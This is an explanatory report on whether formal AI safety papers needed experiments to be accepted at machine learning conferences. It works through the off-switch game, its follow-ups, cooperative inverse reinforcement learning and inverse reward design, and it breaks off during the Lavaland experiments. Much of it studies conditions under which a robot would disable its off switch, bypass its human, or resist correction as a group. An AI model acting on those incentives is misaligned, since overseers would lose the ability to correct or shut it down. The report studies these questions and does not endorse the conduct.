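# Did formal AI safety papers need runnable algorithms and experiments to be accepted at machine learning venues?

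## The question, the venues and the meaning of computable

Formal AI safety is the branch of AI safety research that states its problems in mathematics and then proves or computes something about them. The papers vary widely in how closely their models resemble real machines. Some contain a small game that a reader can solve by hand. The off-switch game, for example, uses players, moves and payoffs to model the worry that a robot might stop its owner from switching it off. Other papers concern ideal agents, which reason and plan with no realistic limit on computation. The best known is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed as an ideal of an agent that learns from reward.

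Most AI research appears at conferences, according to the announcement of the *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*. By a common account, referees at machine learning conferences accepted the theory in formal safety papers mainly when it came with something to run. That could be an algorithm, an experiment in a gridworld (a toy environment in which an agent moves between the squares of a grid), or an experiment with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error.

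The founders of a planned journal give one version of the account in *An alignment journal coming soon*. They write that some foundational work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, deserves a stricter assessment than a blog post gets but lacks "the right shape for a high chance of acceptance at an ML conference". Their example of the right shape is progress on a widely accepted benchmark, which is narrower than an algorithm or an experiment. They were recruiting for a journal that would fill this gap, so their remark is better evidence of what people in the field believe than of what referees did. In *What are good alignment conference papers*, adamShimi reports regular debates over whether alignment researchers should push for mainstream publication and asks for examples as data.

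### A strong and a weak form

In its strong form, the account says that machine learning conferences accepted formal safety papers only if they had an algorithm or an experiment. One accepted paper with neither would refute this, and a handful would show that the first was no fluke. A rejected theory paper does little to support it, because the large conferences reject most of what they receive. The claim is worth testing only if "algorithm" means a procedure that the authors offer for use. Any formula is an algorithm in the trivial sense that a computer can evaluate it, and if that counted, almost no solved game could be a counterexample.

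The weak form of the account is that algorithms and experiments raised a paper's chances of acceptance. A list of accepted papers cannot settle this, because it doesn't show acceptance rates. Suppose a conference receives 100 formal papers, 80 with experiments and 20 without, and the referees accept a quarter of each group. Then 20 of the 25 accepted papers contain experiments, although the referees had no preference for them. Better evidence would come from the rejected papers, from one idea that its authors submitted both with and without experiments, or from reports in which a referee gives the missing experiment as a reason to reject. Equal acceptance rates for comparable papers would be evidence against the weak form, and so would reports in which referees criticize purely theoretical papers for things other than missing experiments.

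Three other explanations could produce the same pattern. Venues have different customs, so a paper without experiments may have gone to a conference where nobody expects them. Authors without experiments may never have submitted to NeurIPS. Referees may also have objected to an unfamiliar formalism, whether or not the paper included a runnable algorithm or experiments.

The second of these is somewhat plausible, judging by what researchers say themselves. In *Agent foundations*, Alex_Altair (2025) describes days of reading mathematics books and trying to prove theorems, and says that "it's hard to even think of how experiments would be relevant". He writes that any experiment he could add would only tick a box on a form. A researcher with that attitude has little reason to write for a conference where he expects referees to want experiments, so his work may never be submitted for them to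 reject.

### The venues

The dominant machine learning conferences are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Their scope is wide. For example, NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* lists "Theory" as a topic alongside computer vision, robotics and reinforcement learning.

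The current NeurIPS rules contradict the strong form of the claim. NeurIPS (2026) asks authors to choose among five contribution types, one of which is for papers whose main contribution is analysis and proof. For that type, it tells referees that "a theory paper shouldn't be penalized for lacking experiments", and it counts a new mathematical framework or definition among the things that can make a paper significant. Another type covers negative results, and the organisers' example is a proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that several fairness criteria cannot all hold at once, a result without any empirical evaluation. However, these rules date from 2026, and many of the papers at issue are years older. The rules are also weak evidence of how referees behave, since the organisers may well have told referees not to penalise missing experiments because they had seen it happen.

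AAAI (the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence) and IJCAI (the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence) cover all of AI, including logic, planning and games between several agents. A safety paper published at either conference passed competitive review, but its acceptance is no evidence of what machine learning referees prefer.

Proofs without experiments are normal at three smaller conferences. The most mathematical is COLT, the Conference on Learning Theory. In the 2026 *Call for Papers*, the organisers describe COLT's focus as primarily theoretical, welcome supporting experiments, and require authors to include every proof. The first topic they list is the design and analysis of learning algorithms. COLT therefore suits a theorem about an algorithm that nobody has run, but is perhaps less suited to a paper about a game between a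 human and a robot in which nothing learns over time.

UAI, the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, has met every year since 1985. UAI's *Call for Papers* (2025) invites theory, methods and applications. According to UAI's *Reminder* (2026), the organisers judge papers partly on the "strength of empirical or theoretical support", so theoretical support can count in place of empirical support. The computer scientist Joe Halpern started TARK (Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge) in 1986. It meets every second year and draws philosophers, logicians and game theorists as well as computer scientists. In TARK's *Call for Papers* (2025), the organisers ask authors to explain the practical or theoretical implications of their work and compare it with the literature, but do not mention experiments.

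Workshops are easy to confuse with the conferences that host them. A workshop is a half-day or full-day meeting on a narrower subject, usually with its own organisers and a lower bar for acceptance. UAI's organisers, in their *Call for Workshops*, want an informal forum that emphasises open problems, and NeurIPS tells its referees that ideas in workshop papers "may be only partially supported or in progress". A NeurIPS workshop paper has therefore not passed the main conference's review, which is the test this report examines. Neither has a preprint, which is a manuscript posted online without waiting for referees. Conferences often accept papers that were first posted as preprints, so a preprint with no venue listed may have been rejected, may still be under review, or may never have been submitted.

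### From a formula to no program at all

Much of the confusion about which theory is "practical" comes from reading too much into the word "computable". Problems range in difficulty, and board games illustrate most of that range.

The easiest problems, such as the game of Nim, have a closed-form solution, a formula that gives the answer directly. In Nim, players take turns removing matches from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, recalls the known rule. A player writes the size of each pile in binary, one number under another, and counts the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move loses against correct play; otherwise that player can win. For example, piles of 1, 2 and 3 become 01, 10 and 11. Each column has two ones, so the player about to move loses against correct play.

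Other problems, such as reducing a fraction to its lowest terms, have no such formula but are tractable because a fast procedure solves them. Euclid's algorithm finds the largest common divisor of the numerator and denominator by repeatedly taking remainders, at most about five for each decimal digit, so two hundred-digit numbers need no more than 500 divisions. Complexity theorists usually call a problem feasible if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows like a polynomial in the length of the input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* sets out this convention. Finding a number's factors by trying every smaller divisor fails that test, since the work roughly doubles with each extra binary digit.

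Perfect chess is computable, but the computation would take too long. A program could list every legal move, every reply, and so on until each line of play ends, which the fifty-move drawing rule guarantees, and then work backwards from the wins, draws and losses to the best first move. Shannon estimated about 30 legal moves in a position, so a move by White and an answer by Black give roughly a thousand possibilities, and forty such pairs give 10¹²⁰ lines of play. He wrote that a machine checking one line every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years for its first move, though his own figures give about 10¹⁰⁶. Hsu (2025), in *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, estimates that modern hardware is faster by a factor of about 10⁸, which still leaves the search far too slow. Whether the distinction between computable and feasible is merely practical is disputed. Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should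 Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that the resources a computation needs bear on philosophical questions too.

Further along the scale, no program gives the answer in finite time, but some program approaches it. The standard case is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given computer program will ever stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1937 that no general method decides this. Suppose that a program H did. Then one could write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to determine whether that program stops when it reads its own text, and does the opposite. When D reads its own text, it stops exactly if it does not stop, which is impossible, so H cannot exist.

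A simple procedure can still guess whether a program stops. It starts with the answer "it never stops", runs the program one step at a time, and changes the answer to "it stops" if the program does. The procedure changes its answer at most once and always ends up with the right one. But while the answer is "it never stops", nothing shows whether it is final, because a program that has run for a year may stop in the next second. Computer scientists call questions that can be answered this way limit-computable. A function f is limit-computable if a computable function φ(x, k) approaches f(x) as the number of steps k grows without end.

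Limit-computable problems are the hardest that an ordinary computer can approximate by guessing and revising its answer. Leike and Hutter (2015) argue in *On the Computability of AIXI* that any definition of a perfect agent should be limit computable, because a model beyond that point would be useless as a guide to practical research. This standard is much looser than requiring an algorithm to run on a laptop, but some questions still fail it, such as whether a given program will eventually answer every possible input. Each input poses a halting problem, there are infinitely many inputs, and no procedure of guessing and revising settles on the right answer for every program.

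### Algorithm, tractable algorithm, experiment

Having an algorithm, having a tractable algorithm and having a successful experiment are different things, though the common account tends to treat them as one. In chess, exhaustive search is an algorithm for perfect play, but it is intractable and nobody can test it on the full game. In 1914 Torres y Quevedo built a device that forced checkmate in the ending of king and rook against king. That experiment succeeded on a special case and left the full game unsolved. Similarly, a proof-of-concept experiment in a gridworld can show that a method works on a small case without showing whether it is tractable elsewhere.

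A theorem can also lack all three. Shannon considers chess with one changed rule, that a player may pass, and proves that White can then always get at least a draw. If White has a winning first move, White plays it. If not, White passes, and Black faces the mirror image of the same position, which also has no winning move. The proof doesn't show which piece to move. Some formal safety results are of this type. A referee of such a paper could ask for an algorithm, for evidence that it scales, or for an experiment, and these are separate demands.

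### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Most formal safety papers take their model of an agent from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn to collect reward. In the general set-up that Leike and Hutter use, the agent repeatedly chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history of actions, observations and rewards. The agent aims to maximise total reward, usually with later rewards discounted. With a constant discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the total is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. A reward of 10 on the third step is then worth 8.1 at γ = 0.9, which is more than a reward of 6 on the first step, but only 2.5 at γ = 0.5.

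A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the simplest such environment. At each moment it is in some state s, which the agent sees in full, and the chance P(s′ | s, a) of moving to the next state s′ depends only on the present state and the action a. In a gridworld the state might be the square that the agent occupies. A reward function R(s, a) assigns the reward. The best achievable value V(s) of a state then satisfies

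V(s) = max over a of { R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) },

where the sum runs over all possible next states. In words, the value of a square is the reward for the best move plus the discounted value of wherever that move is likely to lead.

In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent sees only clues to the state, as a card player sees only one hand. Planning in an MDP, where the agent sees the full state, takes polynomial time, whereas planning in POMDPs is undecidable in general, as Leike and Hutter note from earlier work. Restricted versions of the POMDP problem remain computable. Partial observability matters for safety because a robot cannot observe a person's wishes.

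Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for good behaviour. The observed behaviour never determines a single reward function. For example, a reward function that gives zero everywhere makes every action equally good, so it is consistent with anything a person does. The researcher therefore has to add assumptions about which rewards are likely and how reliably people act on them.

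Bayesian updating is the usual way to add them. The agent starts with a prior, which gives each hypothesis a probability. After each observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's probability by how likely the observation was under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to one. For example, a robot might start out thinking its owner is equally likely to prefer tea or coffee, and assume that people pick their favourite nine times in ten. After the owner picks tea once, the probability of "prefers tea" is 0.9. After a second cup it is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.99. If the owner wants neither and drinks tea out of politeness, the robot becomes just as confident, because its prior left out that hypothesis, and no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

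## The off-switch game: a theorem without an experiment

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) asked when a robot would let a person switch it off. Stuart Russell, a co-author, sums up the worry behind this question as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot with almost any goal does better by staying on, so it has a reason to disable its off switch even if nobody programmed it to preserve itself. In 2015, Soares and colleagues had tried to adjust a robot's utility function so that it would accept shutdown and otherwise behave as before. At best they got a robot that was indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

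In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Dylan Hadfield-Menell recalled that Russell kept meeting AI researchers who did not see the problem, and that the paper was partly an attempt to make it obvious. Hadfield-Menell called the point "frankly not that hard to show with math".

### The game

The robot is considering a single action, which is worth U to the human. U may be negative. The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it, called its belief. The robot moves first and has three options:

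- It can act at once and bypass the human, for instance by disabling the switch. This is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or presses the switch, which is worth 0.

Both players receive the same payoff, so this is a very small assistance game. It lasts one round, and asking costs nothing.

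Let π(U) be the probability that the human lets an action of value U go ahead. Waiting is then worth E[π(U)U], where E stands for the average over the robot's belief. A robot that doesn't wait can get E[U] by acting or 0 by switching itself off, whichever is larger. Its incentive to wait is the difference:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}.

If Δ is positive, the robot does better by leaving the switch alone.

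### Why the robot waits for a rational human

A rational human lets the action go ahead when U is at least 0 and presses the switch otherwise. So π(U)U equals U in the first case and 0 in the second, which is the same as max{U, 0}. For every possible U, max{U, 0} is at least as large as both U and 0. Its average is therefore at least as large as both E[U] and 0, so Δ cannot be negative. If the robot assigns nonzero probability to both positive and negative values of U, both inequalities are strict and Δ is positive, which completes the proof. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the result to a standard theorem of decision theory, that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision.

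For example, suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because a rational human blocks the action when U is −10. So Δ = 4, which is the expected loss the human prevents.

The result holds only if the human's choice depends on U. If lightning switched the robot off at random instead, so that the action went ahead with probability p regardless of U, waiting would be worth 2p in the example, which is never more than 2.

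The robot must also be unsure of U to gain from waiting. If it is certain of U, and U is not zero, then Δ = −U(1 − π(U)) when U is positive and Δ = π(U)U when U is negative (the paper swaps these two cases). Neither expression can be above zero, and each reaches zero only if the human is sure to choose correctly. A robot that is certain that U = 10 and thinks the human errs 1% of the time gets 9.9 by waiting and 10 by acting, so it bypasses her.

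### When the human makes mistakes

Go back to the uncertain robot and let the human err with probability e. She now permits a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth 0.6(1 − e) × 10 − 0.4e × 10 = 6 − 10e. Acting is still worth 2, so

Δ = 4 − 10e,

which reaches zero at e = 0.4. A human who errs three times in ten is still worth asking. One who errs half the time is not, and the robot does better by acting without her permission.

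The paper has a smoother model of error, in which mistakes are more common when little is at stake. This "noisily rational" human permits the action with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)).

The human becomes perfectly rational as β approaches 0, and her choice approaches a coin toss as β grows. In the example, β = 10 gives an error rate of about 27 per cent and a Δ of about 1.3. The incentive falls to zero when β reaches about 25.

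If the robot's belief is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive has a neat form. For a normally distributed U and a smooth function f, a known identity gives E[U f(U)] = μE[f(U)] + σ²E[f′(U)], where f′ is the slope of f. Setting f = π makes waiting worth μE[π] + σ²E[π′]. Now subtract the value of not waiting, which is μ or 0. If μ is positive, the terms in μ leave −μ(1 − E[π]), and 1 − E[π] is the chance that the human presses the switch. If μ is negative they leave μE[π], and E[π] is the chance that she permits an action the robot would have dropped. In both cases the human is overruling the robot's best guess. Writing Pr(C) for the chance that she does so,

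Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

|μ| Pr(C) is the loss if the human's interventions were random. σ²E[π′] is the benefit of interventions that track U, and it is larger when the robot is less certain and when her choices respond more sharply to U. "The Off-Switch Game" illustrates a negative Δ with a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler's judgement is poor, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

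A designer can raise Δ, the robot's incentive to wait, by making the robot more uncertain, but too much uncertainty makes it less useful. "The Off-Switch Game" shows this in a variant where the robot gets a noisy reading of what a customer wants. The robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduces its usefulness more steeply when it has more actions to choose from.

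The main objection to the result is that it depends on the robot having a good model of the human. Suppose the owner in the example errs one time in ten, but the robot estimates one in two. It will act without asking and get 2 on average, when waiting would have been worth 5. Filan raised a similar worry with Hadfield-Menell. He said that a robot that weighs up whether to obey may be brittle if it is wrong about what people want, and that some mistakes are irreversible. He would prefer a robot that complies even when it thinks the order is a bad idea.

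Hadfield-Menell replied that strict obedience is sometimes worse. For example, a driver who has to turn her attention back to the road in an emergency may make a worse choice than the car would. He also pointed to a follow-up with Smitha Milli, the obedience game, in which a human repeatedly picks one of ten actions and the robot may comply or not. When the robot's model included every feature the human cared about, the robot did better by weighing up her orders than by obeying them. Irrelevant extra features did no lasting harm. But when the model left out enough of the relevant features, the robot could disobey in the first round and end up "confidently wrong". He concluded that a robot should weigh up orders only where its designers have identified the relevant features well, and otherwise should defer for a long initial period. He thereby conceded a good part of the objection, since designers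 who have overlooked a feature often don't know it.

The paper itself includes the related caveat that its model treats the human's decision as the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. The philosophy paper *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) gives two more reasons why an AI agent might not defer: it might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain to learn what people actually prefer.

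### What IJCAI accepted

"The Off-Switch Game" consists of a game, two theorems and a corollary with sketched proofs, and plots computed from the model. It has no learning algorithm, no gridworld, and no data from people or robots. It does not present the formula for Δ as a procedure to run.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published "The Off-Switch Game" in the main track of IJCAI 2017, after presenting a version at an AAAI workshop on AI, ethics and society that February. The paper is a clear counterexample to the claim that AI conferences in general required experiments. But IJCAI covers all of AI, not just machine learning, so the paper does not refute the strong form of the common account. Its IJCAI keywords are agent theories, coordination and cooperative games, and referees from those fields would be used to papers that define a game and solve it.

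A single acceptance also does little to test the weak form. In an interview, Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the motivation for an earlier paper on assistance games was "not the kind of thing that you could get through peer review in 2015". He also recalled that existential risk from AI was something of a taboo subject among AI researchers then. If he is right, referees may have resisted the subject itself, and an experiment would not necessarily have helped. But this is one author's recollection, six years later, and he didn't describe a particular referee report.

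### A more general human

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) objected in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* that normally distributed beliefs and noisily rational humans are usually unrealistic, and set out to solve the game for any belief and any pattern of human error. Once the robot has asked the human, she has only two options, so a mistaken choice is the one she would make if she wanted the opposite outcome. They therefore replaced the error-prone human with a perfectly rational one whose utility function is sometimes reversed at random, which let them use ordinary game theory.

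Their answer needs five numbers. Let p be the probability that the action is good, g the average gain if it is good, and l the average loss if it is bad. Let r₁ be the probability that the human judges a good action correctly, and r₂ the same for a bad action. Then waiting is worth p·r₁·g − (1 − p)(1 − r₂)·l, and acting beats waiting when

p(1 − r₁)g > (1 − p)r₂·l.

In words, the robot should bypass the human when the good actions she would block outweigh the bad ones she would block. In the running example, this condition is 6e > 4(1 − e), which gives the same threshold of e = 0.4.

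The preprint's test for when acting beats waiting omits a term, so no robot could pass it as printed, however often the human erred. A deeper problem is that the formula is correct only if the human's chance of error does not depend on how good a good action is or how bad a bad one is. Suppose good actions are worth 1 or 19 with equal probability, and the human always blocks the small ones and permits the large ones. She is right half the time and the average gain is 10, so the formula gives her decisions on good actions a value of 5, but the true value is 9.5. The noisily rational human also errs more when the stakes are small, so the claim to cover every kind of error is too strong.

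A few lines of arithmetic are enough to show both problems. A referee could reasonably ask a theory paper for a worked numerical example, which is much less to ask than an experiment. Wängberg and colleagues report no experiments. Their paper appeared in the 2017 proceedings of Artificial General Intelligence, a specialised conference, and their co-author Tom Everitt helped edit the volume, so we can infer little from its acceptance about what NeurIPS referees wanted.

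### When the robot knows something the human does not

The original game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped that assumption and found that a robot may then bypass even a perfectly rational human whose interests it shares.

Their main example is about deleting files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI assistant knows whether the code it has written is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

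| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. Suppose the assistant always asks before running it. A human on version 1.0 can't tell whether the code is legacy or modern, and expects (3 − 5)/2 = −1 from running it, so she refuses. On version 2.0 she expects +2 and agrees. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. This gains the +3 that the human on version 1.0 would have refused and raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Garber and colleagues state that no other pair of policies does as well.

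They also prove a general version of the original theorem. If the assistant has no useful information beyond what the human has, always asking is optimal. If the human has none beyond what the assistant has, never asking is optimal. Between these extremes, obvious remedies such as better information or limited communication can make the assistant defer less often. In a variant with three software versions, the assistant asks about both kinds of code when the human sees only the first digit of her version number. When she sees the whole number, it asks about only one kind, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Better information never lowers the payoff under optimal play.

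The authors argue that it matters if the assistant bypasses the human, even when she ends up better off by her own measure, because a payoff function may not capture everything she cares about. If it doesn't, an assistant that avoids shutdown to maximise it could still do harm.

The paper has no experiments. It appeared in AAAI 2025's AI alignment track, with most of its proofs left to a longer version online. In that version, Garber and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of policies is NP-hard, so a fast general method would also yield fast methods for a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. They do give a polynomial-time method for a simpler case, in which the human infers nothing from the assistant's having asked her. AAAI's referees therefore accepted a model whose general solution is probably intractable, although the conference version says only that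 it "might be". Because they were reviewing for an alignment track, those referees probably already knew the shutdown problem.

Other recent work on the game shows no clear pattern by venue. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows by formal analysis and examples that agents which each accept correction on their own can resist it as a group. It appeared at AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) uses machine learning models to re-derive earlier results with humans of limited rationality, but it appeared at a symposium on imprecise probability. The most closely related paper at a machine learning conference is *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Russell and others, ICML 2025), which studies assistants that interfere with what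 the human can observe. It combines theorems with an "experimental model" of the trade-offs. That fits the common account, though Emmons and his colleagues may have added the model for reasons other than satisfying referees.

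## Assistance games and inverse reward design: approximate algorithms and toy experiments

The off-switch game is a one-round case of a more general model that the same four researchers had published at NeurIPS the year before. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) opens with two problems with having a robot infer what people want by watching them. A robot that learns a coffee drinker's reward function and adopts it as its own will try to get coffee for itself. And someone who makes coffee as efficiently as she can is a poor teacher, because she has no reason to show the robot where the spare coffee is or what happens if the pot stays on the hotplate too long.

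The paper's remedy is to give the robot one fixed goal, maximizing the human's reward, without telling it at the start what that reward is. The paper has theorems, an algorithm and a gridworld experiment, as the common account would predict, but the algorithm covers only a small part of the theory.

### The game and its reduction to one player

An assistance game has these parts:

- a set S of world states, which both players see;
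- a set of actions for the human and another for the robot;
- a rule T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) that gives the chance of each next state after the human's action a_H and the robot's action a_R;
- a set Θ of reward parameters θ, and a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) that goes to both players;
- a starting distribution P₀ over states and parameters, and a discount factor γ.

The game begins with a starting state and a θ drawn from P₀. Only the human sees θ. At every step, both players see the state, choose their actions, receive the same reward and see what the other did. A solution is a pair of policies that maximizes the expected total discounted reward. The human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn because both raise this total, even though the definition doesn't reward teaching or learning directly.

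Finding the best pair looks very hard. The game is a decentralised POMDP, in which teammates see different things, and general methods for such problems take doubly exponential time. Each player has to allow for everything the other may have seen in private. In an assistance game, however, the only private information is θ, which never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this to turn the game into a problem for a single agent:

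1. Imagine a coordinator who sees the world state and both players' actions, but not θ.
2. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action. It gives the human a rule that assigns an action to every possible θ, such as "make a staple if you prefer staples, otherwise a paperclip".
3. The human applies the rule to her actual θ and acts.
4. The coordinator sees her action and, because it knows the rule, can update its probabilities for θ.

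The coordinator is a single agent, so it faces an ordinary POMDP with |S| × |Θ| states, each a pair (s, θ). It has the same information as the robot, so they have the same belief about θ. Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends only on the current s and the robot's belief, and the robot can forget the rest of the history.

This is exponentially easier than the general problem but still intractable in most cases. POMDPs are already hard to solve because the agent must plan for every belief it might come to hold. The coordinator also has many actions to choose from, since each rule picks a human action for every θ. With 4 human actions and 10 possible reward functions, there are 4¹⁰ rules, or about a million, and the coordinator can combine each of them with any robot action. The reduction also assumes that both players follow the coordinator's instructions, which the paper calls "clearly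 infeasible in reality".

### Paperclips and staples

One small example in the paper can be solved exactly. It uses the apprenticeship version of the game, in which the human acts while the robot watches, and then the robot acts alone. The human can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot can then make 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially treats every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

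Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. An expert who maximises her immediate reward makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects expert behaviour infers that θ is somewhere below 0.5, uses the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gets 1, but the robot concludes that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her own output is worth 0.02 less, but the robot's is worth 4.1 more.

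She does best by choosing one of each whenever 1 + 50 exceeds both 92(1 − θ) and 92θ, which holds for θ between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55). A pure expert would choose one of each only at exactly 0.5. The example therefore proves that expert demonstrations are not always the best response to a robot that expects them. The improvement is small, however, with the total averaged over all values of θ rising from 69 to about 69.3.

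### The navigation experiment

For larger problems, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues needed a shortcut. They assumed that the reward is linear: each state has a list of numerical features φ, such as closeness to certain points on a map, and θ gives the weight of each feature. A robot that uses inverse reinforcement learning then tries to collect the same feature totals as it saw in the demonstration. A good teacher should therefore show it a path whose features resemble the ones it ought to collect later. The algorithm chooses the path τ that maximises

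φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

Here φ(τ) is the feature total along the path, φ_θ is the expected total for someone who knows θ, and η sets how much immediate reward the human will give up to teach.

This is an approximation in two ways. First, it uses the squared distance in place of the reward that the robot later loses from a bad lesson, because that loss takes a lot of computation to calculate. Second, the human responds to a robot whose learning method is fixed, whereas in the full game each player would adapt to the other. The new algorithm is for the human, while the robot runs maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an existing method that treats better paths as exponentially more likely.

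In the first half of each run, a simulated human steered from the middle of a two-dimensional grid while the robot watched. In the second half, the robot started from a random square and acted alone. The researchers drew 500 random reward functions and compared expert with teaching demonstrations on each, using either 3 or 10 features. In expert demonstrations the human went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while in teaching demonstrations the human visited several good areas, so the robot learned more of the map. After teaching demonstrations, the robot lost less reward, and the reward it inferred was closer to the true one on two distance measures (F > 962, p < 0.0001 for all three results).

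Those p-values mean little, since anyone can draw as many simulated reward functions as they like. The experiment adds to the theorem by showing that teaching also helps in randomly drawn problems, but it doesn't show that real people teach this way. In a follow-up, the robot lost the least reward when it assumed the human was moderately noisy. If it assumes the human acts randomly, it learns nothing. If it assumes the human acts perfectly, many reward functions imply the same path, so the human can't signal which is hers.

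### A reward function as evidence

The reward function a person writes for a robot is evidence of what she wants, but it may be misleading. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) worked out how a robot should interpret that evidence. NeurIPS accepted the paper for an oral presentation.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a designer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her reward function works when she tests it on maps of dirt and grass. The robot later meets lava, which she forgot to penalise, and may drive straight into it if it takes her function literally. The function is a proxy for her true reward, and she chose it because it led to good behaviour in the training environment. It is therefore good evidence of how she values dirt and grass, but no evidence of how she values lava.

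To put this in symbols, let w be the weights of a candidate for the true reward, and let p be the weights of the proxy. Let φ(p) be the average feature totals that a robot collects in the training environment when it optimises p. The true value of writing p is then w·φ(p). The model assumes that the designer is more likely to write proxies with a higher true value:

P(p | w) = exp(β w·φ(p)) / Z(w).

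A larger β means a more competent designer. Z(w) makes the probabilities of all the proxies she might have written sum to one:

Z(w) = ∫ exp(β w·φ(q)) dq, over all possible proxies q.

Bayes' rule then gives the robot's belief about the true reward:

P(w | p) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ(p)) / Z(w).

Suppose, for example, that Alice can write only two proxies, one that sends the robot along dirt and one that sends it over grass. She prefers either dirt or grass, with her preferred route worth 1 and the other worth 0. Lava is worth either +10 or −10. All four combinations of route preference and lava value are equally likely at first, and β is 2. Alice writes the dirt proxy. Someone who prefers dirt would do so with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88, and someone who prefers grass with probability 0.12. The robot is now 88 per cent sure that she prefers dirt. The training map contains no lava, so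 lava's value doesn't affect these probabilities, and the robot still assigns equal probability to +10 and −10.

The robot can't leave out Z(w), because it depends on w. A candidate reward that gave every route 10 extra points would raise exp(β w·φ(p)) by a factor of e²⁰, and without Z(w) the robot would wrongly take this as strong evidence for that candidate. But Z(w) is intractable. It integrates over every proxy that Alice might have written, and the robot must solve a planning problem to find φ(q) for even one of them. Statisticians call such a model doubly intractable, because the likelihood contains an intractable constant in addition to the usual one in the posterior.

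The paper offers two approximations. In one, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replace the integral with a sum over a finite sample of weights w₁, w₂ and so on, and include the candidate w itself because this helped in practice:

Z(w) ≈ exp(β w·φ(w)) + Σ exp(β w·φ(wᵢ)).

The other approximation replaces the integral over proxies with the β-th power of an integral over the paths the robot could take in the training environment. This turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The robot computes how it would behave under the proxy, treats that behavior as β expert demonstrations, and infers the reward from them.

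### Planning for the worst case

A robot that maximises its average reward will take any shortcut across lava that saves time, even if it is uncertain about lava's weight, because only the average weight matters, and that is 0 in the example. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore used a pessimistic planner, which samples weights from the posterior and picks the path with the best reward under the worst weights in the sample. If the shortcut saves time worth 2 and lava is worth +10 or −10, the shortcut's worst case is −8, so the robot goes round.

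The planner can use either the single worst set of weights for a whole path or the worst set at each step, which is more cautious. The step-by-step version worked better, perhaps because a limited sample of weights is unlikely to include a set that is the worst for every kind of terrain at once.

A pessimistic planner also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to a feature can change which path has the best worst case, though it never changes which has the best average. If an action's features are all zero, its worst case is 0, and the robot will choose it unless every sampled weight favours the alternative. Of the three reference points tested, the average feature totals from the training environment worked best.

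As the paper concedes, a robot using this planner will avoid everything its designer never considered, even a pot of gold. The authors expected that the robot would eventually have to ask its designer follow-up questions.

### Lavaland

The experiments used a gridworld called Lavaland. Training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. Test maps were 5 per cent lava, 66.5 per cent dirt and 28.5 per cent grass. The experiments measured the share of runs in which a robot entered lava when it took the proxy literally and when it used each of the two approximations.

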